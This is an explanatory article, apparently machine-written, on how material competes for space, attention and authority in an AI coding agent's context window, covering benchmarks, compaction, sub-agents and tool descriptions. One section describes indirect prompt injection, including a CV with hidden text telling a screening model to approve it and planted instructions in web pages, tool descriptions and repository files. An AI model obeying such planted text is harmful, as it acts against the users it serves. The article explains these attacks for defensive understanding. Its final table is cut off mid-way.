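# How competition for space in an AI agent's context window causes errors and prompt injection

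## What fills an agent's context window?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and executing the actions the model specifies. To fix a bug, for example, a coding agent may read files, search documentation, edit code and run tests before it reports back to the user. The model retains nothing between calls. Each call must therefore supply a single block of text, the context, that contains everything specific to the task: the user's request, the rules, the available tools, the contents of the files and what has happened so far.

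Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of a word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account in one call, and its reply counts towards that limit. Instructions, tool descriptions, documents and test output therefore compete for space. Some of the text that gets in is out of date, irrelevant or written by an attacker.

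### One coding task, call by call

The program around the model, called the harness, assembles the context, runs the tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prepares the first call to the model. Much of the context exists before the user types anything. OpenAI's server puts a system message at the top, followed by descriptions of the tools and OpenAI's instructions for the particular model. Next come a message about permissions (which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access, when it must ask first), any standing instructions from the user, and a note giving the working directory. The user's request comes last.

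*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) follows Codex from that point through a small repair. The user asks it to fix a TypeError, the error Python raises when a value has the wrong type, in a file named main.py. On the first call, the model outputs a message that it will read the file and requests a shell command that prints it. The harness runs the command and appends the output, called the tool result, to the context. On the second call, the model receives everything it had before plus the contents of main.py. It identifies the error on line 42 and requests a patch. The harness applies the patch and adds a confirmation to the context. On the third call, the model requests a run of the project's tests. In this example, the tests print so much output that the context exceeds the length at which the harness has to shorten it.

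With less output, the loop would have continued. It ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. The harness shows that message to the user and waits. The user's next request is added after the whole history and starts a new round. Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The context may therefore grow by tens of thousands of tokens after the user types one line.

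By the third call, the context also holds main.py as it stood before the patch. The loop doesn't remove the old copy; it only adds the confirmation of the patch further down. Codex handles its own settings in the same way. If the user changes the permissions or the working directory halfway through, the harness adds a new message and leaves the earlier one in place. According to Bolin, this saves computation. The provider can reuse work from the previous call only for the opening stretch where the old and new contexts match exactly, so after an edit near the top, the model has to process everything that follows again. Appending avoids this reprocessing, but outdated text accumulates in the context.

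### Who writes the context

The harness assembles the context but writes only a small part of it. A typical coding agent's window contains eight kinds of item, which differ in who wrote them, who allowed them into the window and how they go wrong.

| Item | Who wrote it | Who chose to include it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developers of the model and of the agent | The same developers | Its rules conflict, or are too vague to settle a case |
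| User request | The user | The user | It omits a condition, or a later request overrides it |
| Tool descriptions | The agent's developer, the model's provider, outside suppliers of tools | The developer, or the user who connected the tool | Tools overlap, or a description misstates what the tool does |
| Repository instruction files | The project's maintainers, or anyone whose changes they accept | The harness, which loads them automatically | The code has changed since, or the advice does not suit the task |
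| Source files | Programmers past and present, the agent among them | Usually the model, by asking to read them | A comment contradicts the code, or the copy predates an edit |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone whose text is in the collection | A search program, by its ranking | They are stale, incomplete, off the point or malicious |
| Tool results | The tool, and whoever wrote the page or file it returns | The model requests the call; the harness appends the output | Output is cut off, an error message misleads, a page contains a planted instruction |
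| Earlier turns | The user and the model | The harness, which carries them forward | They repeat an early mistake, or a summary has dropped a detail |

Developers have more control over the system prompt than over anything else in the context window, and it can be long. Tirmazi and colleagues report that the system prompt Codex used for GPT-5 was several hundred lines long and covered details as small as which search command to prefer.

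Tool descriptions come from a wider mix of sources. Each one gives a tool's name, an explanation of what it does and the format of its arguments, and the model needs this information in its context to call the tool. Codex supplies some tools, OpenAI's interface adds others such as web search, and the user can connect more through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which outside programs offer tools and data to an agent. Bolin prints a sample list that includes a weather tool from an MCP server. The tool is named as a forecast tool but described as providing weather alerts for a US state, and its arguments are a latitude and a longitude, so the model has no clear indication of what the tool will return. An MCP server can also change its list of tools during a session.

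Repository instruction files, like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, hold guidance for a particular project, such as how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, loads CLAUDE.md files into the context at the start, whatever the task. It loads most other material only when needed, with the model searching for file names or text within files and then opening what looks useful. The model can also print the first or last lines of a large file without loading the rest.

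An older method, still common, is to retrieve text before the model starts work. Retrieval means searching a collection and placing the best-matching passages in the context. Retrieving in advance is fast, but it relies on an index that may describe files that have since changed. Searching during the task avoids the stale index but takes longer, and Anthropic concedes that an agent without good guidance can waste context on dead ends. With advance retrieval, a ranking formula picks the passages, whereas a model searching during the task chooses what to read next based on what it has already read, so one misleading file name can lead it to bring in several irrelevant files.

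Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, uses the term "context assembly" for the process that determines what enters the context window, in what order, with what priority and with how much trust. He points out that MCP does none of this. It standardises the connection to an outside source but does not determine whether the material that arrives is relevant, current or safe. Unless someone adds checks for this to the harness or the prompt, the material enters unfiltered.

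### One sequence of tokens

All the items reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, whoever wrote them. Markers in the sequence divide it into messages and give each message a role. Bolin lists the roles in Codex's opening context, in descending order of weight, as system, developer, user and assistant. The "assistant" role covers the model's own earlier replies. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks instructions from the system message first, then those from the developer, the user and finally tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only where it does not conflict with a higher one.

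The model learns this ranking in training. OpenAI built a set of exercises in which a high-ranking message gives a simple rule, such as to answer only yes or no, and a lower-ranking message is written to make the model break it. A short program checks the answer, and training rewards the model for following the rule. On OpenAI's internal test of conflicts between system and user messages, GPT-5 Mini, a small model, scored 0.84 before these exercises and 0.95 after them. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. These are one company's tests of one small model, so they do not measure the error rate of today's largest systems. They do show that the model follows the ranking imperfectly and improves unevenly with training, whereas a rule built into the software would hold every time without training.

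Attackers used to type database commands into web forms and have the database execute them, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers can now reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that with these queries, the database engine cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever the input contains. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token from all the text so far, including any commands in a document.

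*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate has hidden text in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has followed text it was only meant to assess. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. The candidate only had to send in a CV and needed no access to the recruiter's system.

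*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) explains why training models to ignore every instruction in a tool result fails. Tool results often contain instructions the agent should follow, such as a web page's request for the code it has just sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores them all leaves the user's task unfinished. The model therefore has to judge, case by case, whether an instruction in a document is part of the user's task.

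Dhouib and colleagues treat tool results as the only part of the context that comes from outside the agent's trust boundary. That assumption suits an experiment in which the researchers supply the tools and prompts, but not ordinary use of a coding agent, where a stranger may have written an MCP tool's description or the instruction file in a repository the user just downloaded. Both can enter the context before the first tool call, in places where the model normally receives instructions.

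Software outside the model has to enforce the limits on what an agent can do. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that can block writes to a folder no matter what the context contains. Tools from MCP servers run outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

### Space, attention and authority

Items compete for space, attention and authority in an agent's context window. These kinds of competition are easy to confuse because they can produce the same visible mistake. Items compete for space when the window cannot hold them all, and those left out are missing from the call. Items in the window compete for attention, since a passage can be there and have almost no effect on what the model writes. They compete for authority when they point to different actions and the model must follow one and set the other aside.

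Suppose the instruction file in the TypeError example includes an instruction not to change the arguments of public functions. This is a constraint, an instruction about what the agent must not do or how it must work. The agent's repair changes the arguments of a public function anyway. The harness may have dropped the constraint when it shortened the context. The constraint may have been in the context on every call, 80,000 tokens before the latest test output, without influencing the patch. Or the model may have read a documentation page that contained an instruction to change the arguments, and followed it. The user sees the same faulty patch in all three cases.

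The remedies have little in common. A larger window would have kept the constraint in the context, but it would not have made the model use it or give it priority over the documentation. Filtering planted instructions out of web pages does not restore a rule that the harness deleted. Repeating the constraint near the end of the context may help the model attend to it, but it also takes space.

Different parties also determine the outcome of each contest. Space depends largely on engineering. The developer writes the system prompt, the user connects tools, the harness sets the limits, and the model adds more text with each request. Attention depends on how the model processes long inputs, so developers can influence it only indirectly, through what they include and where they put it. Authority depends on the model's training and on any permissions the harness enforces from outside.

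### A budget for 200,000 tokens

Only the contest for space can be described with arithmetic. The illustrative figures below assume a window of 200,000 tokens and tool results of 4,000 tokens each (2,400 to 3,200 English words by Google's conversion).

| | Many tools | Few tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| Context window | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| System prompt | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tool descriptions | 50,000 | 5,000 |
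| Repository instruction file | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Reserve for output | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Left for the work | 122,000 | 167,000 |
| Tool results that fit | 30 | 41 |

With many tools connected, the descriptions take up a quarter of the window before the agent has done anything, and cutting them to 5,000 tokens makes room for eleven more tool results. Both totals are too high because they leave out the user's request and the model's own messages. If the model writes 500 tokens at each step, the window fills after 27 results with the full descriptions and after 37 with the shortened ones. Reasoning text can lower these numbers further. Anthropic's *Context windows* states that its recent models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default, where it counts like any other input.

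The fixed items are also sent again with every call to the model. An agent that collects 30 tool results makes 31 calls, so 50,000 tokens of tool descriptions add up to 1.55 million input tokens. Reusing earlier computation makes this repetition cheaper but frees no space, because the reused tokens still occupy the window.

Anthropic's interface rejects a request whose input is longer than the context window, and it cuts off the reply if the model reaches the limit while writing. Harnesses therefore compact the context before it reaches the limit, which means replacing older context with a summary or a shortened version to free space. Codex does this once the token count passes a set threshold. Claude Code asks the model to summarise the history, then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Other systems delete selected items without summarising them, often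 the oldest messages or old tool results. Later calls to the model omit whatever compaction left out, even if the harness has kept a full record on disk.

Most leading models now offer about five times the window in this example. Anthropic gives its current Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable models 1 million tokens, and some older Claude models 200,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give Gemini 4 Argon a combined input and output limit of 1,048,576 tokens.

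In a window of 1 million tokens, the agent with many tools would have room for 230 results instead of 30. The extra room costs money. If a request to GPT-6 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price for the whole request. The extra room may also reduce accuracy, since Anthropic warns that recall gets worse as the number of tokens grows, well before the window is full.

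## Why do errors rise before the window is full?

A language model writes each token using attention, a calculation that scores the earlier tokens in the context for relevance and blends their information in proportion to the scores. The proportions always add up to 100%, so an unchanged passage can lose influence when the harness adds text elsewhere in the context.

### A fixed amount of attention

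The function that turns scores into proportions, softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose one relevant token scores s points above n other tokens, which all score the same. Its share of the attention is

e^s / (e^s + n)

| Competing tokens (n) | Share with a lead of s = 8 | Share with a lead of s = 12 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 75% | 99% |
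| 10,000 | 23% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

If the relevant token's attention score is 8 higher than each competitor's, its weight is about 2,981 times theirs. It then receives about 75% of the attention among 1,000 tokens but only about 3% among 100,000, which fill only part of a leading model's context window.

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. If the harness adds one token that scores as high as the relevant one, for instance from an older copy of the same file, the relevant token's share of attention among 1,000 competitors drops from 75% to 43%. Causing the same drop with ordinary tokens would take 2,981 more of them.

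Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if a model's scores stay between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, softmax shrinks every token's share towards zero as the context grows. The proof does not give a length at which a real model starts making mistakes. That length could be very large, because the lead a token needs to keep its share grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens, as Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) show in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. In the formula above, a token in a context 100 times longer needs a lead only 4.6 points larger.

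The formula gives only an intuition for other reasons too. It describes a single attention calculation, called a head, but even a very small model like Qwen3-0.6B has 448 heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers, and different heads pick up different things. Competing tokens in a real model don't all have the same score. Training can also teach a model to give relevant tokens a bigger lead, as in the right-hand column of the table.

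In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution inside a working model. They trained Qwen3-0.6B to read a collection of short documents followed by a query and output the code number of the document that answers it. They enlarged the collection from 500 documents to 10,000, or roughly 1 million tokens, and recorded how much of one late layer's attention output came from the right document. For comparison, they trained an ordinary search program on the same data, which encodes each document separately so that the documents do not compete for attention.

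| Documents in the collection | Right document's share of the layer's output | Language model picks the right one | Search program picks the right one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The right document almost vanished from the layer's output, while the total output shrank by only about a third. Later layers therefore received mostly a blend of wrong documents. But the search program also got much worse, falling to 20.2%, because a larger collection contains more near-matches. That fall roughly indicates how much harder the task became, so dilution could explain only the gap between the last two columns. Some of that gap may also come from unfamiliar lengths, because the language model had trained on collections of just 256 documents.

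The score of Gemini-3-flash, a commercial Google model not trained for this task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over the same range, even though its window could hold the whole collection. The lower score is close to the search program's, so the drop should not be blamed entirely on attention.

Gollapudi and colleagues then tried to repair their model by multiplying its attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. Its accuracy at 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%, although the right document still received less than 2% of that layer's attention. The model can evidently be correct even when the right document gets a small share of attention, so its mistakes can't be predicted from the formula alone.

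### The same question in a longer text

Older tests of long contexts hid one sentence, the needle, in a long stretch of unrelated text and asked the model for it. Models scored almost perfectly, partly because the question usually repeated words from the needle. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) made this test more like real use and ran it on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each needle and its question stayed the same while the surrounding text grew in eight steps across each model's window, so a harder question can't explain why a model answers correctly in the short text and wrongly in the long one.

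All three authors work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software. Customers use it to give a model less text, so Chroma benefits if people believe that long contexts work badly. But the company published its code, so others can repeat the tests. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

In one test, Hong and colleagues asked models for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. They wrote eight needles that answered the question, some worded much like it and others only loosely related, and measured each needle's similarity to the question with five programs that turn sentences into numbers. In short texts, the better models found even the loosely related needles. As the text grew, accuracy fell for both kinds, but faster for the loosely related ones. This matters for agents because a user who reports a bug rarely uses the words that appear in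 the faulty code.

The next experiment added distractors, items that resemble what the task needs but are wrong or irrelevant. If the needle, the text the model had to find, said that a classmate advised writing every week, a distractor might say that a professor advised writing every day, or give advice from the same classmate that the narrator no longer believed. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some did much more harm than others, and the differences grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models more often confidently gave a distractor's answer. The second kind of failure is worse for an agent, because neither the harness nor the user can tell from the reply that something went wrong.

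The structure of the surrounding text affected performance, and nobody has explained why. Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of essays into random order, which left the length and topic unchanged. All 18 models did better on the shuffled text than on the coherent original. The simple formula predicts no difference, because both versions contain the same sentences. Perhaps the sentences in a coherent essay have stronger links to one another, but the study didn't look inside the models.

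In a more realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about past chats, once from the full history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once from only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did clearly better on the short version. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates. Letting the models reason before answering raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

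Every model family became less accurate even at copying text as the text got longer. The models had to reproduce up to 10,000 repetitions of one word with a single different word among them, such as "apples" in a run of "apple". Some outputs drifted into text that was nowhere in the input. The output grew along with the input, so the test also measures how well a model keeps up a repetitive task over thousands of words.

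### Is length the problem, or what fills it?

In Chroma's main test, the filler was real essays and research papers, and the needles shared their themes, so longer inputs also contained more related text. Liu (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and related text in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu kept the length and the position of the statement fixed and changed only the filler, which was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made of similar statements about other codes.

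The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96% to 100% of questions correctly with neutral filler at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but only 11% to 21% with similar statements in the same places. Liu also measured the share of attention that the right statement received. Across 126,473 trials on five models, that share explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in errors, depending on the model, while length explained at most 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no accuracy until the right statement's share of attention had dropped to about 0.35, and then it failed abruptly.

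Part of the huge loss is built into the test, because many of the similar statements gave a different code for the same river and, as Liu describes the task, nothing marked one of them as true. A perfect reader faced with one such rival could only guess and would be right half the time. Statements that a reader could distinguish from the correct one, such as a code for some other object, had almost no effect, although Liu could measure this only in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. Chroma's distractors did cause errors, even though a reader could distinguish them from the needle. They differed from it in a qualification rather than in the one word the question asked about, which may have made them harder to reject.

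Liu's result conflicts with an earlier one. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the other text at its original, distant positions. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, and they concluded that length alone does harm. Liu repeated the procedure and found a similar loss on exam questions. But in the code task, hiding neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. The procedure creates long gaps between positions, which don't occur in training and may cause the drop in accuracy.

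Length can also cause errors without competition. On the exam questions, Liu found that 4,096 tokens of visible blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%. Blank space contains no rival answers, so competition between statements can't explain this drop. The experiments are also limited to one synthetic retrieval task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, apart from one 7-billion-parameter model tested on the exam questions. Competition seems to be the main problem when a model has to find a fact, but it's unclear whether that also holds when the model has to reason about what it has found.

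Anthropic also expects some loss because models see fewer long sequences than short ones in training, so they are less trained to connect distant passages. Developers also stretch the way a model encodes positions to make it accept longer inputs, which makes its information about where tokens are less precise. Anthropic expects these factors to cause a gradual decline rather than a sudden one. Average accuracy over many questions can decline gradually even if accuracy on each single fact drops quite suddenly, as in Liu's data.

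A long task also gives an agent more chances to fail, because it must get every step right. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the agent finishes a 20-step task in 67% of attempts and a 100-step task in 13%, even with perfect attention. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on sequences of 2 to 32 steps with a normal, a padded and a compressed context. In the normal context, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. Padding lowered the success rate but did not make it fall significantly faster as steps were added. With compression, each doubling cut the odds by about half. So when an agent goes wrong late in a session, the length of its context may not be the cause, and compressing it may make things worse.

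### Where the fact sits

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, showed that models tended to use information at the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than information in the middle, an effect now named after the paper. In an agent's context, the system prompt is usually at the beginning and the latest tool result at the end, so most of the agent's work, including files it read earlier, is in the middle.

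Chroma placed its needles at 11 positions and found no notable difference in its main test, although in the copying task the models placed the one different word correctly more often when it came early. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) found that the effect of position depends heavily on the model. They used the novels of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, about 2 million tokens in all, and inserted invented facts about the characters so that a model could not answer from memory. They varied the length of the text from 10% to 100% of each model's window, and varied the depth of the facts in the same steps. Some questions asked for a stated fact, and others required an inference from it.

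A fact's position in the text made almost no difference to the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-flash and Deepseek-v3.2-chat. They found 98.4% and 99.4% of the stated facts over the whole range, and 99% each with the window full, which for Gemini-2.5-flash meant 1 million tokens. Claude-4.5-haiku found 78.7% overall and 68% at its limit of 175,000 tokens. Its score on inferences fell to nearly 50% for facts in the middle, then recovered towards the end. ChatGPT-5-mini found 96.4% overall, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 100,000 tokens, well short of its 272,000-token window. It also found only about 80% of the facts placed exactly halfway through the text.

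A model's effective context for a given task is the longest context at which it still does the task acceptably. These results show that the advertised window is a poor guide to effective context. The model with the largest window was among the best, but so was Deepseek-v3.2-chat, which had the smallest window at 128,000 tokens.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also added an instruction telling the model not to make anything up. For ChatGPT-5-mini with a full window, this reduced invented answers but lowered its score on facts stated in the text from 89% to 72%. The model wrongly replied that facts were missing. The other three models lost two points or fewer. A developer who adds such an instruction after testing on short inputs could easily miss this drop.

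The paper's last experiment scattered ten facts through a full window instead of keeping them in one paragraph. ChatGPT-5-mini found all ten when most were near the edges and none when they were clustered in the centre. The paper treats this as near-certain proof of a structural weakness. But each arrangement had only one test text per prompt, so the ten answers are not independent trials, and a second text might have given a less dramatic result. All four models tested were also the cheaper kind that companies use for high-volume work, and their makers have since released newer ones.

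### Has the effect shrunk in 2026?

The best models have improved a great deal on retrieval tests. The most common test in company announcements is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). Several similar requests are hidden in a long conversation, and the model must return the reply to a particular one, such as the third of eight. The other requests act as distractors, which makes the test much harder than finding one odd sentence.

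Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model scored 76% with eight requests in 1 million tokens, compared with 18.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI gives results for two later models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to 1 million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3% on the same ranges, so on this test the decline that Chroma described has nearly disappeared in the newest of these models.

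The companies ran these tests themselves, and OpenAI reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, which may be a higher level than a customer would pay for. Neither announcement breaks the scores down by position, but an average of 96.3% leaves little room for much lower scores in the middle, at least for this kind of question. The test doesn't show whether Astra can reason over 1 million tokens as well as it can find a passage in them.

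Other tests from 2026 show larger losses. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, and only one model lost nothing. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, lost 26.5 points and fell behind several much smaller ones. Most models also made up answers more often at the longer length. GLM 4.5 Air, for example, made up answers about things the documents never mentioned in 3.4% of cases at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000. Several of the models with the largest losses date from 2024 or 2025, so the study describes models many companies still use rather than the newest ones.

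Agents that search the web for a long time show a different symptom. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four flagship models on three sets of search tasks. Long before the window was full, the models gave up or gave wrong answers that their own output described as doubtful. A test like MRCR can't detect this because the answer is always in the input and the model only has to point to it, whereas a search agent also has to decide whether to keep looking.

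So the effect has shrunk a lot when the best models search for passages, but much less across the wider range of models and tasks. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a commentator's comparison from March, found that reliability differed widely among models that all advertised a window of 1 million tokens. Developers still have to test the model they plan to use on the kind of work it will do.

### Too little context or too much

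Adding material to a context window makes the model more likely to have what it needs, but it also adds distractors. The chance of a right answer is roughly the chance that the context contains the needed passage multiplied by the chance that the model then uses it correctly. This table uses invented numbers to show how the two factors interact.

| Passages included | Needed passage is among them | Model uses it correctly | Right answer |
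|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 70% | 95% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% | 79% |
| 100 | 96% | 70% | 67% |

Adding passages improves the result as long as the first factor grows by a larger proportion than the second shrinks. In this example, 5 passages and 100 passages give the same score, but when the answer is wrong with 5, the needed passage is usually missing, while with 100 it is usually there and the model has failed to use it. A developer who sees only the final score can't tell whether to add passages or remove them.

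The best number of passages also depends on the model. If a better model used the needed passage 90% of the time when given 100 passages, including all 100 would give 86% and become the best choice. The main benefit of progress on MRCR is that developers can be less selective about what they include.

The risk that a search program leaves out a passage tends to rise with the risk that the model overlooks it. Many search programs rank passages by the same kind of similarity that Chroma measured between its needles and questions, so a passage that matches the question loosely ranks lower and is more likely to be left out. If the developer includes more passages to catch it, the model has to find it in a longer context, where Chroma's loosely matching needles did worst.

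Gollapudi and colleagues had their model shortlist documents partway through its calculation, so that the later layers attended to only 256 of the 10,000. Its accuracy rose from 0.2% to 18.8% on one set of questions, and from 0.5% to 78.5% on another. The shortlist must have dropped some right answers, but the gain from removing more than 9,700 wrong ones was much larger than that loss. A stronger model would gain less from this, because it would start from a better score.

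Chroma's comparison of 300 tokens with 113,000 shows the most that selecting relevant text could help. The short version contained exactly the relevant parts because people had already marked them. A search program without those marks would miss some relevant parts and include some irrelevant ones, so a real system would gain less.

### Larger windows

A larger window helps with omission. With 1 million tokens instead of 200,000, the coding agent with many tools could keep almost eight times as many tool results, which matters if the test output it needs would otherwise have been deleted.

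A larger window helps only if the model can use what it holds. Gemini-3-flash had room for all 10,000 documents but picked the right one only 16.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted inputs approaching 1 million tokens but got about a quarter of the longest MRCR questions wrong. GPT-6 Astra did far better, so this limitation varies by model and may keep shrinking. A larger window also removes a reason to be selective about what goes into it. An old copy of main.py that would have dropped out of a small window stays in a large one with the current copy. The model may confuse the two, since nothing else in the context resembles the current copy as closely.

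### Fetching material only when needed

Claude Code already leaves most files out of the context until the model loads them. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* describes this approach as a growing trend.

The evidence that fetching text on demand improves accuracy is mostly indirect. Chroma's comparison of short and long chat histories shows that models do better with only the relevant text, but a model that fetches its own text may not pick the relevant parts, and anything it opens by mistake stays in the context. The search agents that Xia and colleagues studied fetched material as they went, but still accumulated long contexts in which they gave up early.

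Xia and colleagues compared seven methods of managing the context in such searches. They found that the methods helped by reducing the context's maximum length, which led models to keep searching when they would otherwise have stopped. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the extra searching, and that simply making the agent continue might achieve part of the gain. A fair test of any such method would have to let the agents it is compared with search just as much.

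Fetching material on demand adds steps that can go wrong, and the agent can miss anything it has no reason to look for. In the TypeError example, suppose the rule against changing the arguments of public functions is in a file that the harness doesn't load automatically. The agent will open main.py and perhaps the tests. Unless something in them points to the file with the rule, the agent won't read it, and may report success without any sign that something was missing. Material that applies to every task is therefore poorly suited to fetching on demand.

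### Giving sub-agents their own windows

A main agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which is a separate run of a model with its own context window. The sub-agent reads what it needs and returns a short result. If it has to read 40 files to find the cause of a bug, only a paragraph enters the main agent's context, and the files and failed attempts are discarded with the sub-agent's window.

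According to *Context Engineering*, an online guide to building agents, Anthropic reported a 90.2% improvement for a research system in which one agent directs several others, compared with a single agent. The gain is relative, so the success rate can't be worked out from this figure. A rise from 30% to 57% would count as a 90% improvement, and so would one from 5% to 9.5%. Several agents can also read more sources and do more reasoning than one, so it is unclear from the figure alone how much of the gain came from clean context windows and how much from the extra work.

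Xia and colleagues tested a related arrangement in which a model attempts the same search several times in separate windows and a program combines the answers. Filtering the attempts by how the model had behaved improved results by 2.6% to 4.9%, depending on how the answers were combined. Both sides of this comparison used separate attempts, so the improvement isn't comparable to Anthropic's 90.2%. It does suggest that once the windows are separate, recognising which of them produced a bad result can improve results further.

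The weak point of sub-agents is the handover of information to and from the main agent. The main agent writes the assignment, which is the sub-agent's only information about the rest of the task. If the assignment leaves out the rule against changing public functions, the sub-agent may propose changing one. The sub-agent's report can also be too short. For example, it might correctly list three places that call the faulty function but omit that one of them passes its arguments in an unusual order. Because that detail stayed in the sub-agent's context window, the main agent then writes a patch that breaks the call. Sub-agents are much better suited to questions with short answers, such as where an error first appears, than to edits that depend on many small facts at once. Separate windows can also limit what a planted instruction reaches, but a report that doesn't contain the instruction can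 still give the main agent a wrong conclusion.

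## When do more tools make an agent worse?

Another tool can let an agent do more, but its description usually takes up space in the context window on every model call, even when the task doesn't need the tool. The model also has one more tool it could choose by mistake.

### What a tool description costs

A tool description is a piece of structured text. This invented example follows the format of Anthropic's interface and describes a tool that searches a project's bug reports:

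```
{
  "name": "search_issues",
  "description": "Find bug reports in the project's tracker by keyword.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "keyword": {"type": "string"},
      "status": {"enum": ["open", "closed", "all"]}
    },
    "required": ["keyword"]
  }
}
```

A call to this tool must include a keyword and can also include a status. Real tool descriptions are usually longer. Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) estimate 200 to 800 tokens each in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*.

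A single MCP server can bring dozens of tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives approximate counts for a setup with five servers:

| Server | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GitHub (code hosting) | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry (error tracking) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana (monitoring) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
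| Splunk (log search) | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All five | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

The total is close to the 50,000 tokens assumed in the earlier budget for an agent with many tools. Jira, a task tracker, would add 17,000 tokens, and Anthropic has seen tool descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work. The number of tools is a poor guide to how much space their descriptions take up, since Slack's 11 tools use almost as much as GitHub's 35. The same five servers take up only 5.5% of a 1-million-token window, so space is no longer the main problem for agents with the largest windows.

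Long tool descriptions are sometimes worth the space. In an example from Anthropic, a support-ticket tool accepts any text as a due date, without specifying whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". In the company's internal tests, adding sample calls to tool descriptions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%. A developer who shortens descriptions to save space may remove details that prevent malformed calls.

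### Long lists and look-alike tools

More tools make the context longer and increase the chance that two tools look alike. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and getting the arguments wrong, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. Shortening every description would shorten the context but could make similar tools harder to tell apart.

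Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects together in *HumanMCP*. They gave a model a request and a list containing one right tool and a sample of others, then counted how often it chose the right one. Each score below comes from 500 requests.

| Model | 10 tools | 50 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
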